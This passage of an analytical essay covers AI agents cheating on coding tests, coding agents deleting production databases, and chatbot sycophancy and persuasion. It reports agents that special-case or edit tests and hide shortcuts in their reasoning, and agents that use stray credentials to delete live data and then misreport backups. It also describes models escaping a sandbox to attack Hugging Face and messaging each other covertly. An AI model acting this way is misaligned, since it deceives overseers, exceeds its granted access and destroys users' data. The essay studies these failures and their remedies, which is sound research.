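| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and call a human | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call a human | Software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

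Clear instructions nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on short problems but made little difference on the repair tasks, which are closer to programmers' everyday work. The option to stop was much more effective, though it worked far less well on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models.

The wording of an instruction also has unpredictable effects. In METR's 2025 experiment, the model still cheated 80% of the time when asked not to cheat, and 95% of the time when asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, repeated METR's test of o3 on a small scale. The model cheated in all ten runs, and spelling out the rules more clearly did not help. Threatening disqualification for cheating reduced this to three runs in ten. The participant called the threat effective but brittle and could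 not say why it worked.

Restricting access to the tests is more dependable. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. An agent that can't see which years the leap-year tests cover can't write a list of them. But hiding the tests also deprived agents of useful feedback, which made them worse at ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored that performance and stopped the crudest cheat, but agents could still special-case the tests.

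More thorough tests also help, but they have to be very thorough. Skalse and colleagues analyzed a simple case in which a robot is meant to clean every room, but the designer leaves some rooms out of its reward. Roughly, this is safe only if the omitted rooms together matter less than any single included room. Tests for large software projects rarely come near that standard because they omit many things users care about.

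Agents that write their own tests have the same problem, even when they don't cheat. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built software agents for business tasks and wrote internal tests to guide their improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 improved its software by an average of 16.9 points on its own tests, but by only 3.2 points on tests it had not seen.

Another approach is to look for cheating after the fact. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models check transcripts of other agents' work. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the repairs. Some of the cheating they missed came with plausible excuses, such as the need to stay compatible with older software.

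Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and when they cheat, the reasoning often shows it. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. Penalising such reasoning during training can teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts while it goes on taking them.

Google saw this happen by accident in a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The figures appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and are quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned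 ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, talk of shortcuts stayed about the same. The run was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The engineer is right about small, well-specified tasks. On larger tasks, even the best of these measures still allow some cheating or make the agent less useful, and the people in charge may be unable to tell how much cheating remains.

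### What changes as models get stronger

A stronger model should understand better what people want but also find more loopholes, so it could cheat either less or more, and the measured rates don't settle which. In ImpossibleBench, stronger models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated most, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also found more cheating in stronger models, except among OpenAI's. But on a benchmark called SpecBench, stronger models cheated less.

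Results for 2026 models are just as uneven, and the ranking of developers changes from one test to the next. In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same set-up, so often that METR did not trust its estimate of the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of another METR test. Vaid found no cheating by the later Claude Opus 5.5, but cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

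How developers train a model may matter more than how capable it is. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, one model was a version of the other that had received extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The extra training raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%, depending on the pair. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training involved code. Capability still mattered somewhat, since a few of the models without this training could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

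It is clearer that stronger models cheat in more elaborate ways. In March 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched the internet for the answer key and tried to decode it. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In July, according to Rogero, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them. Over the previous two months, they had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems to pass messages to each other, and OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed.

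The independence test gives different results for these cases. In ordinary cheating, people choose the tests, the agent finds a way to pass them, and people trust the result. Only the second step takes any ability, and very simple systems have had enough. Zhong and colleagues mention a 1998 program that evolved controllers for landing aircraft. It got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero.

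Copying a cheat takes even less ability than finding one. GPT-4.1, an older model, rarely cheated in ImpossibleBench. In one of Vaid's experiments, it cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% of the time after seeing one. Two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each also cheated more after seeing one. One strong model in a team could therefore supply cheats that much weaker models would not have found.

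The attack on Hugging Face required skill at hacking, but not human-level ability in every field. A weaker system with the same objective would have failed the test without leaving its sandbox. Someone who expects AI to stall at today's level should still expect attacks like this one, since the models that carried it out already exist. Uneven progress would be more worrying, because automatic tests make coding one of the easiest skills to train. Agents could keep getting better at finding loopholes even if they never learn to run an office.

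## Coding agents that deleted live databases

If a coding agent cheats on its tests and produces software that doesn't work, anyone who notices can discard the software. Mistakes do more harm when the agent can change a production system, meaning one that customers already use. Developers normally try out changes on a separate copy, called a development or staging environment. Between July 2025 and April 2026, three agents that nobody had attacked or tricked destroyed parts of production systems while doing routine work.

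### Three deletions

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building, including records on 1,206 executives. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was using Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-English instructions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and by SaaStr's count had given eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit used a single database for testing and for live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

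The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that the restore function had worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), the company began automatically separating development and production databases, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and faulted Lemkin for believing the agent about the backups. The lasting damage was small, but a user who believed the agent for longer might have given up on the data.

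Accounts of the Amazon incident conflict. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", which means the whole set-up in which a service runs and not just a database. The service interruption lasted 13 hours.

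Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customers inquired about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second such event. It told CRN (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

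Amazon's account and the newspaper's conflict less than the dispute suggests. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources describe Kiro choosing to do so, which Amazon's statement does not address. The two sides disagree about whether an engineer with the same permissions would also have deleted the environment, and nobody outside the company can check.

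The PocketOS incident is the best documented. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it ran into mismatched login details. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what followed. The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

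Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the latest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

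Crane's account makes the loss look permanent because he published it while the data was still missing. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April update reproduced by Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the company keeps separate offsite backups for disasters and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane had written that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

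### The parts of delegation

Handing over a job involves setting the task, granting the authority to do it, supplying the necessary information, approving risky steps and keeping a way to undo mistakes.

| Part | Replit at SaaStr | Kiro at Amazon | Cursor at PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Clear: make no changes | Details not public | Clear: a routine job in staging |
| Authority | Failed: the agent could alter live data | Failed: misconfigured role, by Amazon's account | Failed: a token for managing domains could delete volumes |
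| Information | Failed: users did not know that testing and live data shared a database | Details not public | Failed: Crane did not know what the token could do |
| Approval | Failed: nothing enforced the freeze | Weak: peer review not yet mandatory for production access | Failed: the system deleted the volume at once |
| Undo | Worked, although the agent said it would not | Details not public | Failed at first, but Railway recovered the data within days |

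The limits on what the agent could do failed in all three cases. In the two cases where the instructions are known, the task was clear, so better instructions would probably not have helped much. A code freeze written in a chat is only a request, and Lemkin complained that nothing in Replit could enforce one. Seconds later, he wrote, the agent broke the freeze again. How long the damage lasted depended largely on the ability to undo the deletions.

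An agent can also delete a database mainly because it lacks information. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Anthropic's Claude Code when the agent destroyed his live site and years of course data. According to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), a set-up mistake on a new laptop had caused the software to mix up real parts with duplicates that it could safely delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support.

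Lemkin and Crane both asked their agents for an explanation and got abject apologies. Crane treats his agent's apology as a written confession that it broke every safety rule it had. These apologies are poor evidence of what caused the deletions, because a model writes them afterwards, in reply to a question that already implies guilt. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a backup existed. A better way to find the cause is to recreate the situation, change one thing, and see whether the agent still deletes the data.

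### Rebuilding an incident without its hazard

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did this for 96 reported incidents. They treat each report as a claim that some hazard, such as a shared database, led an agent to cause harm. For each one they built an offline copy of the situation with fake data, and a matched control that was the same except that it lacked the hazard. They then ran agents in both and measured the hazard's effect on a model M as

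τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)].

Here h is the harm, H is the presence of the hazard and ¬H is its absence. do(H) means that the experimenters introduced the hazard themselves. If they had compared companies that share databases with companies that don't, the first group might also have been careless in other ways, and the comparison would have mixed the effects of sharing with those of carelessness.

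In the Replit replication, a user reports that the search function in a demo app is broken, and a code freeze is in force. A file in the project states that testing and production share a database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes all 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, so sharing the database raised the chance of losing the data by an estimated 50 percentage points.

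That average hides large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in its first six sessions or in 60 repeats, so its estimated effect is zero, and other models must have done worse than the average suggests. The replication also relies on a guess that the deletion happened during a test run. SaaStr describes destructive commands after some database queries came back empty, but doesn't mention a test run. The guess is plausible because The Register reports that Replit could not guarantee to run a test without deleting a database.

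Another replication resembles the PocketOS case more closely. It recreates an incident that Australia began investigating in September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including one with statistics from Medicare, the public health insurer. In the replication, the browser had a saved sign-in for a restricted area that the task did not require. Agents used it to enter the area in 14 of 15 sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions. The sign-in was available, as Crane's token was, and most agents used it without asking whether they should.

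Attempts to reproduce the Kiro deletion failed. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 30 repeated sessions, which puts the 95% upper bound on its harm rate at about 11%. Other models did not delete it either, even after attempts to repair the replication. Wang and colleagues note that reports of such cases describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the failed replication does not show that the Financial Times was wrong. It also does not support Amazon's account, because testing that would require the misconfigured role and an engineer to use it.

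### What the replications found

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports and built 108 replications, some of them versions of the same incident. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions.

The study reproduced the reported harm in 96 of its 108 replications (89%), but that is not a rate for current agents. At least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 (53%). Older or weaker models caused it in another 23, and the remaining 16 reproduced it only in later rounds, typically after the researchers had given agents more turns or restored a missing detail of the product. Only 32 of the 108 showed a statistically significant difference from their controls in the main runs.

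Among the 199 incidents that met the study's criteria, the most common root cause was that the agent followed text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding commands in places such as web pages or emails.

| Root cause | What went wrong | Incidents | Harm rate in replications, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted instruction | The agent obeyed text from a web page, email or other outside source | 82 | 0–28% |
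| Unchecked authority | It took a drastic step that people would normally have to approve | 27 | 29–44% |
| Goal overreach | It left its assigned scope to reach its goal | 27 | 21–45% |
| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, file, account or amount | 25 | 17–21% |
| Untrusted component | It used a tool that was malicious or had changed after approval | 21 | 49–73% |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 8 | 0–30% |
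| Fabrication | It stated something false and someone relied on it | 6 | 0–20% |
| Failure escalation | Its attempt to recover from an error made things worse | 2 | 0–17% |
| Manipulation | Someone talked it into the action | 1 | 0% |

The order changes when only incidents that caused real damage are counted. Many of the 199 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product without hurting anyone. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. Wrong targets caused 23 of the 72 and unchecked authority caused 21. These counts may understate attacks because they include only what people noticed and made public, and a stolen password is much easier to overlook than a missing database.

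In the replications, all five models caused harm more often in incidents without an attacker than in those with untrusted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker and in none of its 138 sessions with untrusted instructions. But attackers often succeeded through malicious tools and packages, which had the highest harm rates of any cause because the agents installed and used them as their users had asked.

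These results come from reconstructed incidents, and language models did much of the work. They searched for the reports, checked them against better sources, wrote the replications and reviewed each other's work, while ordinary code decided whether harm had occurred. To check the results, a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original replications. The overall harm rates were similar (11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33), but the two versions agreed for only 6 of the 11 incidents on whether the incident repeated. The totals are therefore more reliable than the result for any one incident.

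Commercial coding tools also did better on deletions than the overall rates might suggest. The researchers ran ten replications of destructive actions in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Each product caused harm in only one of the ten, a case in which the user's files were stored in iCloud and the computer held only placeholders. The agents copied the placeholders and deleted the originals every time. In the Replit replication, both products stopped to ask permission.

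Newer models may do better still. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same set. But deletions continue. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* is about junctions, which are folders that link to other locations. In a similar replication, GPT-5.6-luna followed such links and deleted files outside the intended folder in all 30 repeated sessions.

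### Rules and warnings

The agents rarely showed signs of recognising the danger. Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful sessions from two of the models. In 64 of them, the agent had already received output that revealed the hazard but did not mention it before acting.

To find out what would help, the researchers took the 7 to 11 replications that each model failed most often and changed one element at a time.

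| Change | Harm rate, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85–98% |
| A note after each tool output that says nothing about the hazard | 83–98% |
| A note that states the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A safe way to do the task exists, but the task does not mention it | 67–100% |
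| The task names the safe way | 17–60% |

In the Replit replication, the most effective warning was a note that the tests drop the production database. Such notes worked best on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions that included them. Repeating the rule against changes helped much less, which matches Lemkin's experience of writing instructions in capital letters. This is probably because the agents didn't connect the rule with the step they were about to take. Someone who has agreed to change nothing may still run a test, because tests don't normally change anything.

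Some agents had the information and went ahead anyway. When the researchers reran the harmful steps with one edit at a time, no edit helped in 42 of 208 sessions, not even a warning immediately before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of the 42 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15.

Agents also broke a rule in a replication of how the Hugging Face attack began, when OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages. Each of 70 agents worked on its own task, and 35 could not finish because their decryption key had supposedly gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 posted requests for their key. No agent posted when the file listed a read-only copy instead. In another run, the instructions forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway.

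### Choosing a remedy

People can only write warnings about hazards they already know about. If Lemkin had known that the tests could reach live data, he could have moved the data instead of writing a warning. Warnings make more sense for the companies that build the tools. Railway, for example, could have its system report that a volume belongs to a live service before deleting it, which would help customers who have never thought about the problem.

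Separate credentials can prevent mistakes that nobody foresaw. If an agent's login works only in the development environment, the agent cannot delete production data by running a test, misreading a path or trying to be helpful. Wang and colleagues grouped limited credentials with other technical checks, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps. With these checks, the five models caused harm in 2% to 5% of sessions. With rules and labels addressed to the model, the rate ranged from 0% to 28%, depending on the model.

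The main weakness of technical checks is that they often cover only one way of performing an action. Harm rose again when the researchers reworded or rerouted an action to avoid a check. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but the PocketOS agent unintentionally bypassed this delay by calling an older interface that erased them at once. Separate credentials also fail if the agent can read a file containing a more powerful token, so the separation has to cover everything the agent can read.

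No harm occurred in the experiment's 135 sessions where a person had to confirm each risky step, but that person was simulated and approved only the actions that the task called for. Real users get tired of approving things. Nolan reports that some programmers turn off the prompts to save time, and an Amazon engineer told her that people rely on AI so much that they stop reviewing code. Confirmation can also reduce the share of tasks an agent finishes. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks when it had to ask, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence, though the other models finished a larger share with confirmation than without it. It seems sensible to require confirmation only for a few irreversible actions, so that people still read the requests. Crane suggests approval by text message or email, which the agent cannot supply itself.

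If other safeguards fail, backups that the agent's credentials cannot delete still allow data to be restored, whatever caused the deletion. They limited the damage at SaaStr and PocketOS, though Wang and colleagues did not test such backups separately. They don't help with leaked data or money sent to the wrong person, and only 32 of the 72 harmful incidents in the wild mainly involved data loss. Railway's new policy of holding every deletion for 48 hours offers similar protection, and customers don't have to set anything up.

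For a small company, separate credentials and backups that the agent can't reach look like the best place to start, because neither depends on the agent understanding a warning or on a tired person reading one.

### Would a careless employee do the same?

Amazon's argument that any tool or manual action could have caused the outage is partly right. An employee with Lemkin's database or Crane's token could have deleted the same data. People do make such mistakes, and AI is sometimes blamed for them. One news story reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error. The usual remedy is to give each employee only the access their job requires. This practice dates back to at least 1975 and applies equally well to agents.

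Still, agents differ from careless employees in ways that affect the risk. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows why they are running a command, and understands that production and staging are different even when the software treats them alike. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but the argument seems right in the PocketOS case. An employee stuck on a login problem in a test environment would probably have asked a colleague before searching unrelated files for a token and using it to delete a volume.

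Agents' mistakes also tend to repeat, unlike the occasional slips that "carelessness" suggests. When Wang and colleagues had the same model choose again at the harmful step in each of the 208 harmful sessions, only 14 of the sessions were rare slips. Thousands of companies may run the same model and share its bad habit, whereas one employee's bad habit endangers only one company. Because the mistakes repeat, developers can test a model for known ones before releasing it. The full set of replications costs between 54 cents and $47 per model.

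Nobody knows whether agents make these mistakes more often than people would, because the study had no human participants. A fair comparison would put engineers through the same replications, under similar time pressure and with the same incomplete information. If the engineers did as badly, the objection would be correct about the error rates, but companies would still have to restrict agents' access.

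These harms require little intelligence. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, reproduced a mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency that the five newer models avoided. Across the study, the choice of model explained only 2% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the replications explained 75%. The five models were fairly close in ability, so this doesn't show that ability never matters. It probably did matter in the PocketOS case, because a much weaker agent would have stopped at the login problem, unable to find the token or write the command that used it. As agents get better at working around obstacles, they will also find more of the credentials that people have left unsecured.

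## Chatbots that flatter and persuade

A chatbot can do harm without the access an agent needs to delete a database, because it affects what its users believe and do. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the update had made the chatbot excessively flattering.

### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced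 the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update to ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, rating each response on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Each quality has its own reward signal, and OpenAI chooses how to weight them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

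A made-up example shows how this can happen suddenly. A man asks ChatGPT whether to put his savings into a café. A candid reply that mentions three closed cafés on his street scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for approval. A flattering reply scores 5 for quality and 9 for approval. The reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on approval | Reward for the candid reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
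| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 35% | 6.95 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

If w is the weight on approval, the candid reply outscores the flattering one by 3(1 − w) − 4w, or 3 − 7w, so the flattering reply wins once w passes 3/7, about 43%. Raising the weight from 20% to 35% leaves the candid reply ahead, so an engineer who tested only that change would see nothing wrong. OpenAI had tested its changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

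Approval is a proxy for a good answer, much as passing tests is a proxy for working software. But a chatbot can influence the person who rates it, which a coding agent cannot do with a test. A user who is delighted with a bad plan will press thumbs-up, and the chatbot is then rewarded for bad advice because it persuaded him.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for a similar reason. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their use of the product with those of other users. The results were good, as expected for a model trained to please users. Automated tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI relied on the user data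 and test results and released it.

OpenAI has called that the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users like the new model. Its explanation of the cause is plausible but less certain, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment retraining the model without the thumbs signal.

### Was it manipulation?

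*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into four elements but does not claim that all four are necessary, because philosophers disagree about that.

| Element | Meaning | The GPT-4o update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | Present |
| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behaviour serves an objective | No evidence |
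| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Partly present |
| Harm | People would have been better off without the influence | Plausible but unmeasured |

The incentive is the clearest of the four. Two years before the update, Carroll and colleagues warned that training a model on human approval rewards it for winning approval by any means, including manipulation.

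Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues want to distinguish a system that influences someone systematically to reach a goal from one that just happens to influence them, and this does not require the system to have a mind. One sign of intent would be a change of tactics when the system's influence stops working. GPT-4o's flattery was systematic, but training could have produced it as a habit, without any planning during the conversation.

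Users could see the flattery, and their complaints were among the reasons OpenAI withdrew the update. But they had little reason to suspect that the model's personality had changed, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it. If the model warmly encouraged a user to stop speaking to his brother, he might have thought it was responding to what his brother had done, when the encouragement was an effect of the update.

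Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. That is difficult for a social media feed, since nobody agrees on what a neutral feed would look like. It should be easier for GPT-4o, because the earlier version provides a baseline. OpenAI could have compared what users of each version went on to do, but it published no such comparison.

So the case counts as manipulation under definitions that don't require intent, but probably not under those that do. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional under US financial law but not under UK law. For software, it seems better to leave intent out of the definition, because requiring it would exclude most of the harm from training on approval, and nobody has a reliable way to measure intent in a model.

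### Feeds that rank for engagement

The influence emerged because OpenAI rewarded the chatbot for winning users' approval, though nobody at the company set out to manipulate them. Social media companies had the same problem years earlier with algorithms that rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or share.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user, along with the latest ones from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users about both sets in random order. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards a political out-group, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological set. Users slightly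 preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they did not prefer its political ones.

Under the independence test, this harm needs very little ability. The company chose engagement as the target, other users wrote the angry tweets, and the algorithm only had to predict how readers would react. A much cruder program that sorted tweets by number of replies would probably also favour arguments. Carroll and colleagues add that companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings by hand, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to promote them.

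However, seeing angrier posts does not necessarily change anyone's politics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. Engagement ranking clearly affects what people see and how long they stay, but its effect on their opinions is much less certain.

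A chatbot trained on approval can do more than a ranking algorithm, which can only choose from what other people have written. The chatbot can write a reply to one user's particular doubts, then adjust it when he objects. This takes fluent language, which GPT-4o had, but not human-level ability. Carroll and colleagues also point to the period over which a company optimises. A system that maximises the next click can learn to write a tempting headline, while one that maximises use over a year could learn to make people dependent on it, which would be harder to detect.

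### What makes a chatbot persuasive

People can also build or use a chatbot to change minds on purpose. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most experiments measure how far opinions move, but either one could cause the change.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had no persuasive conversation.

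Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to a person's views and background, which many people have feared most, added less than half a point on average.

The most effective tactic was to give people a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

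When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o tried to persuade people mainly with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other tactics. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model trying to make many claims runs out of good ones.

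Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether training could make small models persuasive. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the listener's mind most, and the system sent that one. This raised the small model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinion by nearly 12 points.

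The small model did this with help from a version of GPT-4o, which chose its replies. When the researchers instead trained Llama to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, they found no significant improvement. The experiment therefore shows that someone with modest resources can build a highly persuasive system, provided they can also rent or copy a larger model to select the replies.

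### Debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, including skilled debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations. Participants talked by text and were not told whether their partner was a person.

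| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but did not become significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI was on average.

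Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants could not screen out the errors, and whether they thought a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to how much of what the persuader said was false.

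Canvassers normally work face to face, and speed would matter less there because nobody can recite 37 claims in a doorstep conversation. The experiment compares them with AI over text, which suits AI, although more and more campaigning happens that way.

The AI also changed behaviour. In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy decision, so the ratio may not hold for larger sums.

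Most of the persuasion had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Deliberate persuasion doesn't depend on human-level AI either. Llama-3.1-8B is clearly not a general intelligence, but it moved opinion by about 6 points in the 2025 experiments before any training for persuasion. That is close to what the canvassers achieved in 2026, though the comparison is rough because the issues differed. The leading models' advantage came from writing relevant claims very quickly, which is a narrow skill.

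### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

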